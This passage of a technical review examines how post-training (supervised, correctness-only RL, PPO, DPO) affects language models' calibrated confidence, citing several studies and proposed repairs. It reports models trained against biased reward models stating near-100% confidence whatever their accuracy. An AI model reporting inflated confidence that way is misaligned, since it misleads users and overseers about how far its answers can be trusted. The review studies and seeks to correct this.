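The base model's better calibration could also be recovered from the post-trained model. *BaseCal* trained a single linear map from the post-trained model's last layer to the base model's last layer, without any graded answers. Applying the base model's output weights to the result gave an ECE of 0.04 for Llama on TriviaQA, almost as good as running the base model. Post-training had evidently changed how the model computed probabilities from its internal activity, without removing the information needed for calibrated ones. If the same is true of a learned skill of stating confidence, a model might retain the skill after preference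 training even if its stated confidence becomes less calibrated.

### Supervised and correctness-only training

The type of later training matters as well. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples, either by supervised learning or by correctness-only reinforcement learning. One training set was CommonsenseQA, with OpenBookQA as the new test. The other was OpenAI's collection of safe and unsafe prompts, with XSTest as the new test. Confidence was the probability of the token that gave the final decision. These are averages over the three sizes:

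| Test | Accuracy: original | Supervised | Correctness only | ECE: original | Supervised | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (familiar) | 75% | 76% | 80% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86% | 87% | 91% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI moderation (familiar) | 79% | 86% | 89% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| XSTest (new) | 80% | 83% | 85% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Supervised training improved calibration, and most of the improvement carried over to the new tests. Correctness-only training also lowered the ECE, but only because accuracy rose. The correctness-only model's accuracy and ECE sum to 98–100% in every row, so its average confidence was about 99% regardless of the questions.

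Part of the difference arises because the supervised models answered immediately, while the models trained by reinforcement reasoned first. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each question from the original models, the decision token had a probability above 99% in between 95% and nearly 100% of the replies, because the reasoning had already settled the answer and the token only repeated it. The reward therefore had almost no well-calibrated replies to reinforce. Similarly, a calibration reward has little effect on confidence numbers that a model almost never writes.

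Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, included preference training in a similar comparison. They started from a Qwen3 4B model already trained with reinforcement learning and gave it three kinds of further training on the same seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen label or, for free-form answers, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

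| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO slightly worsened the ranking but lowered ECE by about 5 percentage points, and the rise in accuracy would account for 3 of those points. Xie and colleagues trace DPO's overconfidence to its loss, which depends only on how much more the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one than it did before training. Widening that gap always lowers the loss, and the loss does not tie either reply's probability to how often that reply is right.

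These results concern token probabilities, so they can't simply be applied to stated confidence.

### What reward models do to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after preference training. They first compared published versions of Llama 3 8B before and after PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm most common in RLHF) and of Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, both models gave a wider range of ratings before preference training and mostly ratings near the top of the scale afterwards.

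To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of better and worse replies from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added random confidence scores that were either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply the high one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than they did without scores. Their preference for high scores could therefore override quality. Ordinary preference data rarely contains confidence scores, so the reward models had never had to learn when a high score was justified.

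A short calculation shows what such a bias could do to a model with a useful confidence signal. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate a small step of reinforcement learning as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(z)\,e^{\eta r(z)},$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the probability of writing reply $z$, $r(z)$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the reward model adds a bonus $b$ for high confidence whatever the answer, each step multiplies the odds of writing a high number by $e^{\eta b}$, for right and wrong answers alike.

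Suppose a model writes "high" on 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If training multiplies the odds of writing "high" by 16, the model writes it on 98% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.59. The ranking gets worse because most of the written confidences are now tied, whereas a shift in accuracy would have left the ranking intact.

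This mechanism requires training replies that contain confidence scores. Leng and colleagues tested that condition by running PPO on 20,480 prompts in two ways. One version never asked for a confidence, while the other asked for it in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Both used the ordinary, biased reward model. The table shows averages for Llama 3 8B over six datasets, with direct answers. It includes two repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, and the last column assumes that the model was overconfident throughout:

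| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 94% |
| PPO, no confidence requests | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 95% |
| PPO, with confidence requests | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 100% |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 87% |

When training included confidence requests, the model ended up stating almost 100% confidence on every dataset, as the calculation suggests, but its confidence barely changed otherwise. According to the paper, plain PPO worsened calibration, but Llama's ECE fell in 9 of 12 dataset-prompt combinations, largely because accuracy rose. Mistral 7B fits the paper's description slightly better, since its average ECE for direct answers rose from 0.396 to 0.401.

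Preference training may harm calibration even when it never asks the model for a confidence. The Llama result doesn't rule this out, because Llama already stated about 94% before PPO and separated right from wrong answers barely better than guessing, so it had little calibration to lose. A model with good confidence fine-tuning might average 60% and have much more to lose. In Damani and colleagues' work, correctness-only training pushed stated confidence to nearly 100% even though the training never asked for it.

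#### The repairs

PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers made two copies of each reply, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score, and trained the reward model to favour the high score on the preferred reply and the low score on the rejected one. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it assumes that preferred replies are more often correct.

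PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a reply, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares that with a running average $\Delta$ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

A reply that scores one point above average therefore gains a point at full confidence and loses one at zero confidence.

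Neither repair trains the model to state a true probability. For a given reply, the PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so the model does best by stating 100% if the reply is above average and 0% if it is below. DualStake's reward has the same weakness. PPO-M teaches only which of two scores is better. This may be why the repaired models still had high ECEs and, on direct answers, AUROCs close to 0.5. Mistral's average ECE was 0.41 after PPO with confidence requests and 0.33 after PPO-M, but its AUROC after PPO-M was only 0.52. The repairs did little harm to the models as chatbots. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, Llama scored 8.00 with plain PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

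A third method, CDPO, had better results. It adds PPO-M's two comparisons to the DPO loss. Leng and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO and gave it either CDPO or more ordinary DPO on the same pairs of replies. These are averages over the six datasets when the model reasoned before answering:

| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 62% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
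| After DPO | 64% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Then more ordinary DPO | 66% | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Then CDPO | 65% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

In the third row, more DPO without any confidence term lowered the ECE by 9 points and improved the ranking, while accuracy rose by only 2 points. Preference training therefore doesn't always make stated confidence worse, and its effect may depend on the pairs it uses. The researchers kept only pairs in which one reply was clearly better, which could make quality easier to learn.

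### Where confidence training acts in the network

Where a network stores a skill may affect whether later training erases it. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same reward as RLCR. Its ECE was 0.049, compared with 0.383 for the original model, and its accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 34.5%.

Training mainly changed the model's output at the confidence digit and barely affected the word "Confidence" just before it. At the digit's position, the internal activity kept nearly the same geometry in every layer, by a measure based on how similarly the network represents different examples. When the researchers read a provisional confidence from each layer, the difference between the two models appeared in the late layers. The original model ended with a high number for both right and wrong answers, while the trained model moved towards low numbers for many wrong answers. The researchers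 conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

Later training could easily overwrite the skill if most of it is a final step that maps an existing signal to a digit. A general push towards high digits could undo that mapping without changing the signal. This is only a hypothesis, since Guo and colleagues did not train their model any further. In *BaseCal*, a linear map recovered much of the base model's calibration, which shows that post-training can affect token probabilities in a similar way.

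There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The weights changed outside the last layers too, although the effect was most visible in the last layers. Replacing the internal activity at the digit's position hardly changed the output, while replacing it at random points in the reasoning had a much larger effect, so the digit seems to draw on information spread over the whole reply. Even if the mapping is narrow, preference training might leave it intact, because ordinary conversations seldom involve a confidence digit. The progressive divergence in late layers that might seem to support the hypothesis occurred in a different model in the same study, which learned to write a special marker whenever its reasoning became doubtful.

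One could test the hypothesis by training a probe on the model's internal activity before and after preference training. If the stated confidence got worse but the probe did not, the signal would have survived. Restoring only the late-layer weights from before preference training would then show whether the damage was in those layers.

### Ways to protect the skill

#### Calibrating last

The best-supported remedy is to put confidence fine-tuning after all other training. Many of the successful experiments already work this way, because they start from finished chat models such as GPT-4.1-mini. CDPO also improved both calibration and discrimination in a model that had finished DPO, and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 13.4 to 15.9. (More ordinary DPO gave 14.3.)

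Xie and colleagues also did their supervised training last, and their results show that training in this order can lower accuracy. The model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when they trained it on the standard solutions to GSM8K, but rose to 94.6% when they used its own correct solutions instead. A calibration stage should therefore train on the model's own replies, as most confidence fine-tuning does.

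Calibrating last may also reduce transfer. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the model's ranking of answers by confidence carried over to new subjects less well when it learned to state confidence after correctness-only training than when it learned both together. Calibrating last also doesn't protect calibration if a customer later fine-tunes the model.

#### Adding confidence to the reward

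A developer can instead reward calibration during the later stage. Ma and colleagues found that rewarding answers and confidence separately improved calibration and kept accuracy competitive in their main model, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Wang and colleagues found that models that began with CalibSFT wrote about twice as many distinct confidence values per question during reinforcement learning as models that did not. Their reinforcement learning always included a reward for calibration.

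These rewards compare confidence with known answers, which most preference data lacks. PPO-M and PPO-C instead use preference as a substitute for correctness, and their weak rankings suggest that it is an imperfect one. For a question with a known answer, a developer could score the confidence with a proper scoring rule and the rest of the reply with the reward model.

#### Mixing in confidence data

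Developers could also mix confidence examples into the later training. They often use this approach, called replay, to stop a model forgetting older skills. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* that the usual obstacle to replay is that outsiders cannot get the original training data. That should matter less here, because a developer who has done confidence fine-tuning already has the examples, perhaps only a few thousand.

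No study appears to have tested replay for this purpose, but its components have worked separately. Zhang and colleagues showed with *LoVeC* that DPO can itself teach calibration. Their method still beat the best earlier one when Llama 3 8B labelled its own training pairs in place of GPT-4o, so the extra data need not depend on a stronger model. But in the PPO run with confidence requests, adding those requests without a sound way to score the replies made calibration worse than leaving them out. It also lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 8.00 to 7.81, which Leng and colleagues attribute to repeating the same instruction in so many prompts.

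#### Smaller steps on unfamiliar data

A gentler form of later training might protect calibration without any confidence data. Prashant and colleagues prove that the damage one training step can do to an old skill is limited by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ times the square root of the current training loss $L$. Their method, FINCH, therefore sets

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant, so the model takes smaller steps when the new material is unfamiliar. They measure the old skill by the probability the model gives to correct old replies, so in principle the bound would also cover well-calibrated confidence statements.

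In one experiment, Qwen3 4B learned facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary supervised training raised its accuracy on the new facts from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered its MMLU score by 19.6 points. FINCH reached 83.3% accuracy, lost only 0.8 points on MMLU, and preserved confidence calibration better. Using a lower learning rate throughout was not a good substitute, since it raised accuracy on the new facts to only 65.8%. The FINCH result is encouraging but only indirect evidence that learned calibration survives preference training, because the model had not been fine-tuned to express confidence and the later training was supervised.
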